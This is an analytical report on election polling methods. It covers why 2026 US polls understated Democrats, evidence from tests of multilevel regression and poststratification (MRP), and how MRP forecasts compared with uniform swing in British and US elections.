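Morris considers whether Democrats, or people moving towards them, were less willing to answer surveys, or whether pollsters reached the right people but guessed wrong about which of them would vote. To tell these apart, Morris used a poll run by Morris's newsletter, *Strength In Numbers*. The poll weights all adults so that their recalled 2024 votes match Trump's 1.5-point win over Kamala Harris. Among respondents who said they would definitely vote in 2026, Harris had won by 5.2 points. Among people who did vote, she had won by about 5 points, according to a separate survey called the Voter Poll.

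The two surveys also agreed on how people had changed sides. In the newsletter's final poll, 9 percent of Trump voters who said they would definitely vote were backing Democrats, compared with 7 percent in the Voter Poll. Harris voters split 97 to 2 for the Democrats in both. In the September and October polls, respondents who said they would definitely vote preferred Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the actual result. The interviews had therefore captured the Democrats' lead, and Morris concludes that likely-voter models lost that information. The models that relied most on past voting appear to have had the largest errors.

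The Voter Poll's figures allow an estimate of how much turnout mattered. If the 2024 electorate had voted again, with the same rates of switching, the Democrats would have led by about 4 points. With returning voters who had backed Harris by 5 points, the lead would have been about 10. People who hadn't voted in 2024 chose Democrats by 71 percent to 25, and if they made up a tenth of the electorate, the lead would rise to nearly 14.

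A turnout score based on voting records could easily miss both changes, because it is low for people who skipped 2024 and high for regular Trump voters who have lost interest. In 2014, people with no record of voting in the previous midterms also leaned Democratic, but 64 percent of them did not vote, so giving them less weight improved the forecast. Stated intentions were the better guide in 2026, although they had made the 2014 estimate too Democratic.

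Other analysts also found a large change in turnout. In *Turnout and the uniform partisan swing* (Grossmann, 2026), the analyst Lenny Bronner attributes most of the Democratic gains in Senate races to Republicans staying home and Democrats turning out, with differences between states. This supports Morris's premise that the electorate had changed, but it doesn't show that pollsters' models missed the change. Keeter (2026) adds in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* that Democratic supporters were more likely than Republicans to take surveys before the election, so a simple shortage of Democrats in the samples is an unlikely cause.

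However, the argument has gaps. Morris acknowledges that the test would not detect a shortage of Trump voters who had switched to the Democrats. The most detailed evidence also comes from Morris's own poll, and even that poll understated the Democratic margin, with a final published lead of 12 points.

Before the election, Nuttycombe and Foley offered a rival explanation in *Total Recall Bias*. They argue that some people who voted for Trump in 2024 no longer admit it, which distorts any poll weighted by recalled vote. If 50 of a poll's 100 respondents voted for Trump and 5 of them deny it, the pollster sees 45 Trump voters and gives each more weight to bring the total back to 50. Those 45 are the ones who still like Trump, so the poll exaggerates Republican support. They estimate the resulting error at 1 to 2 points, which is too small to explain the whole miss.

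They also describe a larger mistake, making *likely voters* match the last presidential result. The average poll of Virginia's 2025 election for governor in effect did this, although the people who turned out had been about 6 points more favourable to Harris than the state as a whole. Their organisation, State Navigate, instead weighted its Virginia polls by party identification and came within 0.3 points of the exit poll's figure for the 2024 vote.

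Something similar seems to have happened nationally in 2026. Nuttycombe and Foley found that in the average poll since September, respondents' recalled 2024 vote was 2.2 points more Democratic than the actual result. In a national poll, that would mean an electorate that had backed Harris by 0.7 points, but the people who voted in 2026 had backed her by about 5. Based on the Voter Poll's figures for vote switching, that difference would account for nearly 4 points of the 5-point miss in the House margin. The estimate is rough because the average includes state polls and only about half of pollsters publish recalled vote. It also can't separate the two explanations, since either a turnout model or weighting could make a poll's electorate too Republican.

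Morris warned in September that the way pollsters were making their samples politically representative might lead them to underestimate Democrats. In *How the polls underestimated the Democrats* (Morris and Nir, 2026), a podcast recorded after the election, Morris still defends weighting by past vote. The two positions are compatible if pollsters match their samples of all adults to the 2024 result, as the newsletter's poll does, and estimate turnout separately.

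*New York Times*/Siena, which samples from voter files, came first in Stevenson's ranking of pollsters, with an average miss of 2.10 points. YouGov averaged 3.98 points, InsiderAdvantage 4.88 and Emerson 7.15, although these three had not polled all six Senate races. A pollster can evidently use a voter file without a large error, which complicates the case against voter files. How much weight a pollster gives to past voting is a separate decision from where it gets the names.

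First place was partly luck, however. With the margins of sampling error that *New York Times*/Siena reported, even a pollster with a perfect turnout model would miss the lead by about 3.6 points on average. The direction of the misses is more informative. *New York Times*/Siena understated the Democrat in at least five of the six races, and by about 2 points on average across all six. AtlasIntel overstated the Democrat in four races and badly understated the Democrat in Texas, so its errors nearly cancelled out. YouGov and InsiderAdvantage understated the Democrat in every race they polled. *New York Times*/Siena seems to have understated Democrats as most other pollsters did, but by less.

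Pollsters will be able to test Morris's explanation directly once states add the 2026 election to their voter files. Those who sampled from a file, or matched their respondents to one, can recalculate their final polls using only the respondents who voted. If the Democratic lead in the national polls rises from 9 points to about 14, the likely-voter models caused the error. If it stays near 9, the error came from who answered the polls or how pollsters weighted them.

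## Tests of MRP on past surveys and elections

Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) estimates the opinions of types of voter instead of named people, so it doesn't require a voter file. Pollsters use it mostly to turn a national survey into estimates for each state or constituency. Researchers have tested these estimates against past election results and against surveys large enough to serve as a benchmark.

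### How MRP works

MRP starts with a survey that records each respondent's opinion, area and a few traits such as age and education. The pollster can use only traits that the census or a similar source counts in every area. In *How Should We Measure District-Level Public Opinion?* (2010), Warshaw and Rodden had to leave out age because the census tables for congressional districts did not combine it with race, sex and education. They also left out each respondent's religion, which the American census doesn't record.

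The pollster then fits a logistic regression to the answers, as for a support score. In a simple version, each person's total is

*s* = constant + effect of age group + effect of education + effect of area

and the probability of supporting the party is again 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). The regression is *multilevel* because the effects follow equations of their own. For areas, a typical one is

effect of area = *b* × the party's past share in the area + remainder

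The pollster assumes that the remainders follow a bell curve centred on zero and estimates the curve's width from the survey. *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors* (Gao, Kennedy and colleagues, 2019) sets out the general form, in which each trait has a set of effects that follow such a curve.

The bell curve pulls thinly sampled areas towards what the rest of the model predicts for them. In a simplified version that works directly in percentages,

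estimate = *w* × average of the area's own respondents + (1 − *w*) × prediction from similar areas

where *w* = *n*/(*n* + *k*). Here *n* is the number of respondents in the area, and *k* is the variance of opinion among people within an area divided by the variance of the remainders. On an evenly split question, the variance among people is 0.25. If areas typically differ from the prediction by 5 points, the variance of the remainders is 0.05², or 0.0025, and *k* is 100. A constituency with 15 respondents then gets a weight of only 13 percent. If 60 percent of those 15 people back the party and the prediction from similar areas is 45 percent, the estimate is 47 percent. With 400 respondents it would be 57 percent. (FiftyPlusOne's correction for pollsters' habitual leans uses the same formula, with *k* equal to 5.)

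For the poststratification step, the pollster needs a table of how many people of each type live in each area, and this table can be very large. *Voting patterns in 2016* (Trangucci, Ali and colleagues, 2018), a study of the presidential election, divided American adults by state, ethnicity, sex, marital status, age and education into 33,561 types. It used 56,946 survey respondents, fewer than two per type, which was too few to estimate each type separately from its own average.

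The last step is a weighted sum:

estimate for an area = sum of (people of each type × predicted support in that type) / all people in the area

For a constituency with three types of voter, the calculation looks like this:

| Type | Share of voters | Predicted support | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 30% | 60% | 18.0 |
| Younger non-graduates | 30% | 45% | 13.5 |
| Older non-graduates | 40% | 35% | 14.0 |
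| Total | 100% | | 45.5 |

The party's estimated share is 45.5 percent. In a constituency where half the voters were graduates and the other two types made up a quarter each, the same predictions would give 50 percent.

The table uses shares of voters, but a census counts residents, so an election forecast also needs a turnout estimate for each type. In an example table by Trangucci and colleagues, a row of 400 people with a 40 percent chance of voting and 50 percent support for Donald Trump among voters gives him 80 votes.

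Places with identical populations may still vote differently, and the area effect allows for this. If the party has always done well in the first constituency, and the area effect adds 0.4 to everyone's *s*, support rises to 69 percent among graduates, 55 percent among younger non-graduates and 45 percent among older ones, and the constituency's total rises from 45.5 to 55 percent. Computer simulations of the electorate in the early 1960s had no such term. Warshaw and Rodden recount that Ithiel de Sola Pool and Robert Abelson assumed a given type of voter behaved the same way in every state.

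### MRP against splitting a national survey

The simplest way to estimate opinion in each area is to split a national survey by area and average the answers within each one. Political scientists call this *disaggregation*, and most tests of MRP compare the two methods.

Park, Gelman and Bafumi (2004), in *Bayesian Multilevel Estimation with Poststratification*, fitted MRP to polls taken before the 1988 and 1992 presidential elections and compared the estimates with the result in each state. MRP outperformed the models political scientists commonly used at the time. However, they expected it to be most useful for measuring opinion on issues in each state, not for forecasting elections.

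Lax and Phillips tested MRP for estimating state opinion in *How Should We Estimate Public Opinion in The States?* (2009), using more than 100 surveys on gay rights and the 1988 election data. Splitting a survey by state worked well with a large sample but deteriorated quickly as the sample shrank, while MRP hardly deteriorated. They concluded that about 1,400 respondents nationwide could be enough for respectable estimates of opinion in every state.

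Warshaw and Rodden extended the test to smaller areas. They merged three surveys with more than 100,000 respondents and treated the averages from about three quarters of the answers as the true opinion in each of 436 congressional districts. They then drew 500 smaller samples of each size from the remaining answers and applied both methods to them. On same-sex marriage, MRP with a national sample of 2,500 had a smaller average error than splitting a sample of 30,000 by district. MRP's errors were about half as large as those from splitting in districts with fewer than 10 respondents, but the two methods were equally accurate in districts with more than 120. The weighting formula implies this convergence because *w* approaches 1 as the number of respondents grows.

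They also compared the estimates with votes in five states that had held referendums on banning same-sex marriage and whose results could be added up by district. The estimates came from a 2004 survey in which about 17,000 people answered a question on the subject.

| Type of district | Average error from splitting the survey | Average error from MRP |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional | 6.8 points | 5.6 points |
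| State senate | 10.2 points | 6.6 points |

The gain was larger for state senate districts because a survey of 17,000 people has only about nine respondents in each of the almost 2,000 districts. In referendums on the minimum wage and stem cell research, MRP's errors were about a quarter smaller than those from splitting the survey.

An average error of 5.6 points is too large to call close contests, although the method did not cause all of it. The survey question was about laws permitting same-sex marriage, while the referendums were on constitutional amendments prohibiting it. The estimates also describe all adults, not just those who voted.

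Still, this was a weak baseline for MRP, since nobody would forecast a House race from the 39 or so respondents per district in a survey of 17,000. A tougher comparison is with the district's vote in the last presidential election, which is public and needs no survey. Warshaw and Rodden found that this vote's correlation with opinion on six issues was generally between 0.6 and 0.7. MRP did substantially better on four of the issues at every sample size. On the minimum wage and the privatisation of social security, the presidential vote did slightly better unless the survey had 30,000 respondents.

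### Questions on which MRP does badly

The early tests of MRP covered few issues, and two of the tests included same-sex marriage. In *How Does Multilevel Regression and Poststratification Perform with Conventional National Surveys?* (2013), Buttice and Highton tested MRP on 89 policy questions, each with at least 25,000 respondents. They treated those respondents as the whole population, drew 200 samples of 1,500 for each question, and compared MRP's state estimates with the state averages in the full data.

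The average correlation between the estimates and the full-data averages ranged from 0.09 on one question to 0.91 on another, with a median of 0.56. It was below 0.5 on 33 of the 89 questions. Questions on abortion, gay rights and stem cell research averaged 0.81, compared with 0.51 for all the others, so the favourable early results were partly due to the choice of topic.

Buttice and Highton also compared MRP's typical error in a state with the spread of opinion across states. On nearly half the questions, the average error was more than 0.75 of the standard deviation between states. If state opinions follow a bell curve, giving every state the national average produces an average error of about 0.8 standard deviations. For many questions, then, MRP was little more accurate for individual states than the national average would have been.

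The cultural issues were easier partly because states differ more on them. Differences between states made up 2.4 percent of the total variation in opinion on these questions, compared with 0.9 percent on the others. On a question that divides the country evenly, 2.4 percent means that states typically differ from the average by about 8 points, and 0.9 percent means that they differ by less than 5. When states differ less, the same absolute error distorts their ranking more.

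Lax, Phillips and Ghitza (2013), defending MRP in *Mister P*, object that the benchmark, the state averages in the full data, is itself noisy for small states. In Buttice and Highton's own example, a survey of 30,000 people included only 95 from Vermont. An estimate can be close to true opinion in Vermont and still differ from the average of those 95 people. Ghitza reran the test with MRP estimates from the full data as the benchmark and took the counts of each type of person from the census. The correlations rose by about 40 percent on average.

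Ghitza's benchmark may make the estimates look more accurate than they are, because it relies on the same kind of model and both could make the same mistake about a state. Ghitza responds that the model has a separate term for each state, which lets the state's own respondents determine the benchmark. This is convincing for California. But with the value of *k* in the earlier example, 95 respondents would determine only about half of Vermont's estimate, and the model would determine the rest. The true correlations probably lie between the two sets of figures.

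The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Lax, Phillips and Ghitza accept that MRP's results vary and that careless use can mislead. Lax and Phillips expect MRP with a small national sample and a sensible model to have a median error across states of about 2.7 points, and between 1.4 and 5.0 points on most questions. Caughey and Warshaw (2019) conclude from the earlier tests that MRP predicts held-out data better than splitting a survey does, and Buttice and Highton found the same for most of their questions.

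In a reply that Gelman (2013) published, Buttice and Highton stress that it is difficult to judge the quality of MRP estimates from a single survey when nobody knows the true values, as is the case before an election. This point holds regardless of the argument about benchmarks. The usual remedy is cross-validation, which leaves out some respondents and checks how well the model predicts their answers. In simulations by Kuh and colleagues, this reliably identified the best and worst models for estimating a population total, but ranked those in between incorrectly. Researchers also don't always warn readers about the problem when they publish estimates. Amaliah (2022) reviewed 71 articles for *Visualising Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* and found that most of the graphics showed no uncertainty, and that the most popular format was a map with one colour per area.

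### The Xbox polls of 2012

MRP can also correct a survey whose respondents differ greatly from the electorate. Polls of whoever chooses to answer have been distrusted since 1936, when the magazine *Literary Digest* received more than two million replies to a mail-in survey and predicted the wrong winner of the presidential election. Wang, Rothschild and colleagues (2013) tested whether modern statistics could correct such a poll.

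During the last 45 days of the 2012 presidential campaign, about 346,000 people answered questions on their Xbox games consoles about how they would vote. Men made up 93 percent of respondents but only 47 percent of the electorate, and people under 30 made up 65 percent of respondents, compared with 19 percent of the electorate. The raw answers suggested a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost to Barack Obama by 4 points. After adjustment with MRP, the estimates were in line with those of leading poll analysts, who had combined hundreds of conventional polls.

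The sample was lopsided but large enough to include about 24,000 women. This mattered because MRP can give a small group more weight but can do little to correct for a missing one. Wang and colleagues adjusted for demographics and also for party identification and 2008 vote, which are both strongly related to how people vote. This let them correct for a surplus of Republicans among players of the same age and sex.

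The team also needed to know the make-up of the 2012 electorate, and assumed that it would match the 2008 exit polls. In one version of the analysis, with 6,528 types of voter, they later replaced the 2008 figures with those from the 2012 exit poll and got nearly identical results. Assuming that the electorate would match the previous election's would have worked less well in 2026, because the people who voted that November had favoured Kamala Harris more in 2024 than the 2024 electorate as a whole had.

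The Xbox study shows that MRP can correct severe sample imbalances when it has the right variables. It gives little evidence that individual-level models outperform aggregate forecasts, because the adjusted Xbox data matched what analysts had already obtained by averaging polls. Wang and colleagues argue, however, that such data can be faster and cheaper to collect.

MRP can also be applied to conventional polls after an election. *Predicting 2016 State Election Results* combines national survey data from that year with census figures to estimate turnout and candidate preference in each state, and presents the resulting forecasts as superior. But anyone who builds a model after a surprising election knows which kinds of voter the earlier forecasts got wrong, and can easily favour a specification that corrects those errors.

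### What more detail about voters adds

MRP already divides people into thousands of types, and an analyst can always add more. Lax, Phillips and Ghitza advise against most additions when estimating state opinion from a small sample. In Lax and Phillips's tests, adding income or religious categories did not improve accuracy on average. They also did not need *interactions*, which let one trait change the effect of another, such as education mattering more for women than for men. Ghitza adds that interactions matter much more when estimating opinion in groups within a state.

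Political variables are more promising. Pew Research Center's *Comparing MRP to raking for online opt-in polls* reports that in earlier tests on surveys of online volunteers, the choice of variables mattered much more than the statistical method. Adding political variables to the demographic ones made the estimates more accurate. This fits the theory that the most useful variables are those related both to people's votes and to their willingness to answer surveys.

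The difficulty is finding out how common each political type is. Trangucci and colleagues planned to include each person's past presidential vote. The census doesn't record it, so they used estimates that the pollster YouGov had made for people in a census sample. Dividing the population by past vote as well as the other six traits left the table too sparse, so they dropped past vote.

A voter file offers another solution, because it records people's past turnout and, in some states, their party registration. Ghitza and Gelman (2020), in *Voter Registration Databases and MRP*, show how analysts can use such files to improve estimates from political surveys. Their main example estimates how registered voters chose in the 2012 presidential election, after the result was known, so it demonstrates what the data can support but isn't a test of forecasting. (Ghitza worked for Catalist, a company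 that sells voter data.)

Another approach keeps the same variables but uses machine learning to find more complicated patterns in them. James Bisbee's *BARP* (2019) replaces the multilevel regression with Bayesian additive regression trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees. This method can capture interactions that the analyst didn't specify, and Bisbee found that it could substantially improve on the standard multilevel model. In a 2024 re-evaluation, Max Goplerud found that well-specified multilevel models perform about as well as machine learning. Bisbee's results therefore seem to be due more to the simplicity of the multilevel models he used for comparison than to any special ability of the trees.

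An analyst can also improve MRP by adding an assumption instead of more data. The standard version pulls the effects for all age groups towards zero but does not otherwise relate them. Gao and colleagues link the effects of neighbouring age groups, on the assumption that people over 75 resemble those slightly younger more than they resemble 25-year-olds. In simulations where older people were unlikely to respond, the version with the strongest links had the least bias. This should help whenever opinion changes gradually with age, but it could hide a sharp break between generations.

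MRP's tendency to favour simple patterns also has a drawback. Pollsters commonly adjust surveys by *raking*, which changes respondents' weights until the sample matches the population on each trait separately. In *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification*, Giordano, Cima and colleagues (2026) derived approximate weights for MRP that show how much each respondent contributes to an estimate. They applied both methods to a Twitter survey that asked 4,364 women whether they had kept their surnames when they married a man. In the raw data, 46 percent had. MRP lowered the estimate to 29 percent, and raking lowered it to 26 percent.

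Both methods used education and decade of marriage as separate traits. MRP's weights matched the population closely on each trait but not on combinations of the two, such as graduates who married in the 1980s. Raking's weights did match on those combinations. However, MRP's estimate was more stable, with a standard error of about 1.6 points compared with 2.1 for raking. The true percentage is unknown, so the example doesn't settle which estimate was better, but it does show that fitting a model with detailed types can still leave those types in the wrong proportions.

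### What area-level data contribute

Warshaw and Rodden tested where MRP's accuracy comes from by building the model up in stages, with samples of 5,000 people. A model that used only race, sex and education beat splitting the survey on five of the six issues. A model that used data on each district and state, but no individual traits, was substantially more accurate still on every issue, and almost as accurate as the full model on most of them. They still recommend including individual traits, because this takes little effort and improved the estimates for four of the six issues.

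Buttice and Highton found a similar pattern across 89 survey questions. They measured how well individual traits predicted people's answers to each question, and how well a state's presidential vote and share of religious conservatives predicted average opinion there. MRP was much more accurate on questions where the two state-level measures were strong predictors, but barely more accurate where individual traits were. The state-level measures explained 63 percent of the variation between states on the cultural issues, compared with 31 percent on the other questions.

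In a survey of 1,500 people, 25 states can expect fewer than 20 respondents each, so MRP gives their answers very little weight. The estimates for those states depend mainly on the types of people who live there and on the state-level predictors. States have fairly similar mixes of age, sex and education, so the state-level predictors account for most of the differences between their estimates.

Pollsters still need survey respondents to estimate how opinion this year varies with past results. Area data also summarize information about individuals. Warshaw and Rodden's model without individual traits, for example, included each district's average income and share of military veterans.

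They left election results out of the model so that other researchers could use the estimates to explain elections. Forecasters have no reason to do this. Park and colleagues used each state's previous presidential vote as a predictor, and Trangucci and colleagues used each state's pre-election polling average. Both are aggregates that a forecaster without a model of voters would also use.

An MRP model can give almost the same forecast as uniform national swing. This happens when one extra point of past support in a constituency adds one point to the estimate and nothing else in the model distinguishes constituencies. Any advantage for MRP must then come from survey evidence of where support has changed, such as a shift among graduates that matters more in some seats than in others. A comparison with a split survey can't measure that advantage. Warshaw and Rodden's comparison with the presidential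 vote comes closer, but they were estimating opinions on policy, and a past result should predict the next election better than it predicts views on the minimum wage.

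## Live election forecasts from 2017 to 2026

Forecasters can compare MRP directly with uniform national swing in British general elections, because they can apply both to the same national vote shares. Forecasts published before the vote also avoid hindsight, which can make a method look more accurate than it is in a retrospective test.

### Britain in 2017 and 2019

Most final polls before the June 2017 general election pointed to a Conservative majority. YouGov's MRP model projected 302 seats for the Conservatives and 269 for Labour, both short of the 326 needed for a majority in the House of Commons. The Conservatives won 317 and Labour 262. The forecast made MRP famous in Britain.

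YouGov's MRP result was impressive, but it is weak evidence that constituency detail beats uniform swing, because the model also had better national vote shares than the polls. YouGov's last conventional poll put the Conservatives 7 points ahead and its MRP put them 4 ahead, and they won by about 2.5. Applying uniform swing to the MRP's vote shares would also have produced a closer contest than most pollsters expected.

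In 2019 YouGov's final model projected 339 Conservative seats, a majority of 28, with a range of 311 to 367 seats. The party won 365, just inside that range, and had a majority of 80.

In a review of its own forecasts, YouGov (2024) reports that it called 92 percent of seats correctly in both 2017 and 2024. The 2024 result is better because about 300 of the 650 seats changed hands that year, compared with only 70 in 2017. A forecast of no change would have been right in 89 percent of seats in 2017 but in little more than half in 2024.

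YouGov's final model underestimated the Conservatives' seats at all three elections, by 15 in 2017, 26 in 2019 and 19 in 2024. Three misses in one direction could be chance, but they could also come from an error that a larger sample would not remove.

### Seat totals and single seats in 2024

In the July 2024 general election, Labour won 411 seats and the Conservatives won 121. Peter Inglesby collected the forecasts that named a winner in every constituency and graded them in *Evaluating Predictions for the General Election*. The seat-total error below is the root-mean-square error of the number of seats forecast for each party. The last column is the root-mean-square error of the forecast vote shares across all parties and constituencies. The Labour totals come from Martin Rosenbaum's *Election prediction models*, which used Inglesby's data.

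| Forecast | Method | Labour seats | Seat-total error | Seats called correctly | Vote-share error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain Predicts | Published polls, not MRP | 418 | 7.4 | 551 | 5.0 |
| Manifold | Prediction market | | 8.9 | 555 | |
| YouGov | MRP | 431 | 10.2 | 573 | 3.2 |
| More in Common | MRP | 430 | 10.4 | 548 | 4.5 |
| The Economist | Published polls | 433 | 11.2 | 555 | 4.0 |
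| Focaldata | MRP | 444 | 14.9 | 551 | 4.5 |
| Survation | MRP | 470 | 34.6 | 531 | 4.8 |
| Savanta | MRP | 516 | 45.0 | 497 | 5.8 |

(In a *prediction market*, people bet on an outcome and the price serves as its probability. Manifold's traders use play money.)

Britain Predicts, a model that Ben Walker built for the *New Statesman*, forecast the seat totals most accurately but predicted the wrong winner in 80 seats. It predicted Labour wins in 33 seats that the party lost and Labour losses in 26 that it won. These errors mostly cancelled out, so Labour's total was only 7 seats too high. YouGov predicted 22 more seats correctly, although its total was further out. For comparison, the broadcasters' exit poll, which asks people how they have just voted, had a seat-total error of 9.9 and predicted 552 seats correctly.

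YouGov's own figure of 92 percent is slightly higher than the leaderboard's 90.8 percent. The difference seems to come from ten seats that YouGov called ties. Rosenbaum counts 58 mistakes if all ten are treated as wrong and 53 if half are, and 53 mistakes would put YouGov at about 92 percent.

YouGov's result was not typical of MRP. The median of the seven leaderboard forecasts that clearly used the method called 531 seats correctly, fewer than Britain Predicts, The Economist or the market. The political writer Sam Freedman, who named winners without forecasting vote shares, got 564 right. Savanta's timing partly explains its weak result, because it did its fieldwork in the middle of the campaign and could not pick up late changes. But Survation updated its forecast on polling day and was still among the weakest.

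Forecasters might not have done as well without MRP. Several MRP forecasts were public before the election, so the market's traders, Freedman and the analysts who combined published polls could all have learned from them. Rosenbaum describes some of the other models as reflecting the MRP polls.

Electoral Calculus, a forecasting company, published both an MRP forecast and one from its "strong transition model", a rule for converting national vote shares into seats. The MRP had a slightly smaller seat-total error (26.4 against 29.6), but the rule called more seats correctly (538 against 508) and had a smaller vote-share error (4.5 points against 5.3). The more detailed method had no general advantage, though this isn't a clean test because the two forecasts may have started from different national vote shares.

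All 13 statistical models in Rosenbaum's comparison predicted the wrong winner in the same 12 seats, including four that independent candidates won with strong support from Muslim voters. Twelve of the 13 also predicted that the Conservatives would lose Harrow East, which has a large Hindu population, but the party increased its majority there. Rosenbaum suggests that the models may have given too little weight to religion as distinct from ethnicity. A model can only estimate how a type of voter behaves from the cases in its data, and a constituency with a popular local independent is unlike the others.

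### Uniform swing on the same polls

Survation's forecast allows a better test than the leaderboard does. The day after the election, *2024 general election MRP model post-mortem* (Hanretty, 2024) compared the forecast with uniform swing using the same vote shares. The political scientist Chris Hanretty had worked on the model himself, but he did not assess it leniently.

The model had forecast 40.7 percent of the vote in Great Britain for Labour and 22.5 percent for the Conservatives. Labour got 34.7 percent and the Conservatives 24.4, so the forecast gap between them was almost 8 points too wide. Hanretty calculated how many seats each party would have won under uniform swing if the forecast vote shares had been right. He applied the swing separately in England, Scotland and Wales, which makes it a slightly harder benchmark to beat than a single swing for the whole country.

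| | MRP forecast | Uniform swing, same shares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 470 | 379 | 411 |
| Conservative | 68 | 195 | 121 |
| Liberal Democrat | 59 | 36 | 71 |
| SNP | 14 | 15 | 10 |

Uniform swing missed Labour's seat total by 32, compared with 59 for the MRP, but was further out for the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats. Across all parties, the misses add up to 146 seats for the MRP and just over 155 for uniform swing, so the model's constituency detail made the seat totals only slightly more accurate.

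But uniform swing got close to Labour's total only because two large errors cancelled. The polls overstated Labour's vote share, and uniform swing underestimated how many seats a given share would win. Before the election, analysts calculated that Labour needed a uniform swing of 12.7 points from the Conservatives for a bare majority. The actual swing was about 11 points. With accurate vote shares, uniform swing would have put Labour near or below 326 seats, even allowing for its gains from the SNP in Scotland, which is around 85 or more seats below its actual total.

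The MRP did much better with accurate vote shares. Hanretty reran the model after weighting each respondent by their party's true share divided by its forecast share, so a Labour supporter counted for 34.7/40.7, or 0.85 of a person, and a Conservative for 1.08. The median forecast for Labour fell from 470 seats to 406, 5 short of the result, and the forecast for the Conservatives rose to 112. Nearly all of the error in Labour's total therefore came from the forecast of the national vote, rather than from how the model distributed that vote between constituencies.

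For the vote in each constituency the balance was different. These are root-mean-square errors, in percentage points, across all parties and seats:

| | Survation's vote shares | True vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| MRP | 5.55 | 5.08 |
| Uniform swing | 7.61 | 7.07 |

(Inglesby's leaderboard lists Survation at 4.8, so its method must differ somewhat.) Correcting the national vote reduced each method's error by about half a point, while replacing uniform swing with MRP reduced it by 2 points. This is good evidence that modelling types of voter helps predict individual seats. MRP improved accuracy most for the Conservatives and Labour. For the Greens, the SNP and Plaid Cymru, uniform swing was more accurate than the MRP, in some cases only slightly.

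MRP did better because the Conservatives lost the most vote share where they had been strongest. Their share of the British vote fell from 44.7 to 24.4 percent. In a seat where they had won 60 percent, uniform swing would reduce their share to 40 percent, which is usually enough to hold the seat, while proportional swing would reduce it to 33 percent, which might not be. Peter Kellner argued that British history favoured uniform swing, but the result supported the proportional pattern that Hanretty had noted in Survation's estimates in April 2024.

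However, proportional swing is also a simple rule that doesn't require a survey of individual voters. Before the election, Hanretty cited work by Stephen Fisher and Jake Dibden showing that very large swings can be proportional. A forecaster who had read that work could have applied the rule to an ordinary polling average. Hanretty's post-mortem compares the MRP only with uniform swing, so the 2-point gain may overstate how much the detail about voters contributed.

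Hanretty had also tried an even simpler calculation, plotting the winning party's lead in votes against its share of seats in past elections held under the same voting system around the world. A 19-point lead, roughly what Survation's model showed, corresponded to 442 of 650 seats. That was closer to the 411 Labour won than the 470 from an MRP with almost ten thousand parameters. As with uniform swing, an offsetting error helped, since Labour's real lead was about 10 points.

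Uniform swing projected a comfortable Labour majority at the 2024 general election, with 379 seats using Survation's vote shares and 370 using the average shares from several MRP models. The final national polls had Labour ahead by 15 to 25 points, so most people would have expected a clear Labour win. Anthony Wells of YouGov therefore overstated the difference MRP made when he argued, according to The Week in Polls' *How did the pollsters do at the general election?* (2024), that without it people relying on uniform swing would have expected a hung parliament. But Rosenbaum is right that uniform swing did not indicate the scale of the Conservative defeat, while the MRP models did.

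### Errors in the national vote

The conventional polls also overstated Labour, so the national error was not peculiar to MRP. Hanretty checked two possible causes in Survation's data. The model had counted respondents as voters if they put their likelihood of voting at eight out of ten or more, but changing that threshold made almost no difference. The older interviews did not explain the error either, because dropping them would have lowered the Conservative share further. He concluded that the sample itself was probably wrong.

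Focaldata's *Review into our performance at the 2024 UK general election* (2025) found that a better turnout model helped. The company predicted turnout using panels from the British Election Study, whose organisers had checked electoral registers to see who voted, instead of relying on what respondents said. This cut Labour's lead in its final unpublished poll by 1.8 points, but left it at 16 points. The company later found that it should also have weighted respondents by their past vote and interest in politics, which would have lowered Labour's share from about 40 percent to 38.2 percent, still 3.5 points too high.

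Some voters also changed their minds. YouGov interviewed the same people before and after the election, and Labour's share of their reported votes was about 2.4 points lower than its share of their earlier voting intentions. More detail in the pre-election poll could not have removed this part of the error, although misremembered or misreported votes may have contributed to it.

### Correcting flat estimates

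Because MRP pulls estimates for thinly sampled constituencies towards those for similar places, it can make a party look too weak in its best seats and too strong in its worst ones. Pollsters call this *attenuation*. In 2024 it would have lowered the Conservatives' forecast seat total, because they were defending strongholds with much smaller vote shares than before.

YouGov corrected for this with an algorithm it called *unwinding*. The algorithm uses past elections to estimate how widely each party's vote usually varies between constituencies, then stretches the model's estimates to match. YouGov credits it with several correct calls of Conservative wins, including Huntingdon and Broxbourne. In effect, it adds aggregate information about past results to a model of individual voters.

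Focaldata worried that past patterns might not hold, so it developed a version that takes the spread from the survey instead. Its published forecast used only a basic correction. In a later test, the full version was more accurate for five of the seven main parties.

Hanretty is sceptical of unwinding, which adjusts the spread of the estimates. Survation's original estimates showed signs of attenuation, but these disappeared for the three largest parties once he corrected the national vote. He thinks unwinding improved other pollsters' seat totals by hiding the effect of a bad sample. YouGov's figures are consistent with this, since it overstated Labour's vote by 4 points but its seat total by only 20. Unwinding would have given back some of the seats that the error in the national vote had taken from the Conservatives.

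Offsetting errors can't easily explain the rest of YouGov's record, though. It had the smallest vote-share error on the leaderboard and called the most seats correctly. Both measures count each constituency separately, so errors in different seats can't cancel out. YouGov also attributes its accuracy to the more than 150,000 people it interviewed for its three campaign projections. The leaderboard can't show how much of YouGov's lead came from those interviews and how much from the algorithm.

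### MRP forecasts outside Britain

YouGov has since used MRP in several other countries, with mixed results. Its final model for the Australian election of May 2025 projected 84 seats for Labor, which won 94 of 150. Conventional polls had also underestimated Labor, so the model again seems to have shared their error in the national vote. In Canada, a few days earlier, YouGov projected a majority for the Liberals, but they won 169 of 343 seats, three short of a majority.

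Both forecasts correctly predicted the largest party, but so did ordinary polls. Germany's February 2025 election is less useful for testing constituency-level forecasts, because parties' seats there closely follow their national vote shares.

### The US House in 2026

Democrats won more House seats in the 2026 midterms than any of the main published forecasts predicted. They had won at least 258 by November 22 (PBS News, *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats*, 2026) and 259 by December 2 (Skinner, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*, 2026). Three seats were still undecided: one in Minnesota, where the Democrat led by 324 votes before a recount, and two in Louisiana, with runoffs on December 12. The final total will therefore be between 259 and 262.

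| Forecast | Date | Democratic seats | Shortfall from 259 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook Political Report | 19 October | 225 to 235 | 24 to 34 |
| CBS News/YouGov | 25 October | 229 | 30 |
| Focaldata | 3 November | 237 | 22 |
| ElectIt, if the polls were right | Before the election | 239 | 20 |

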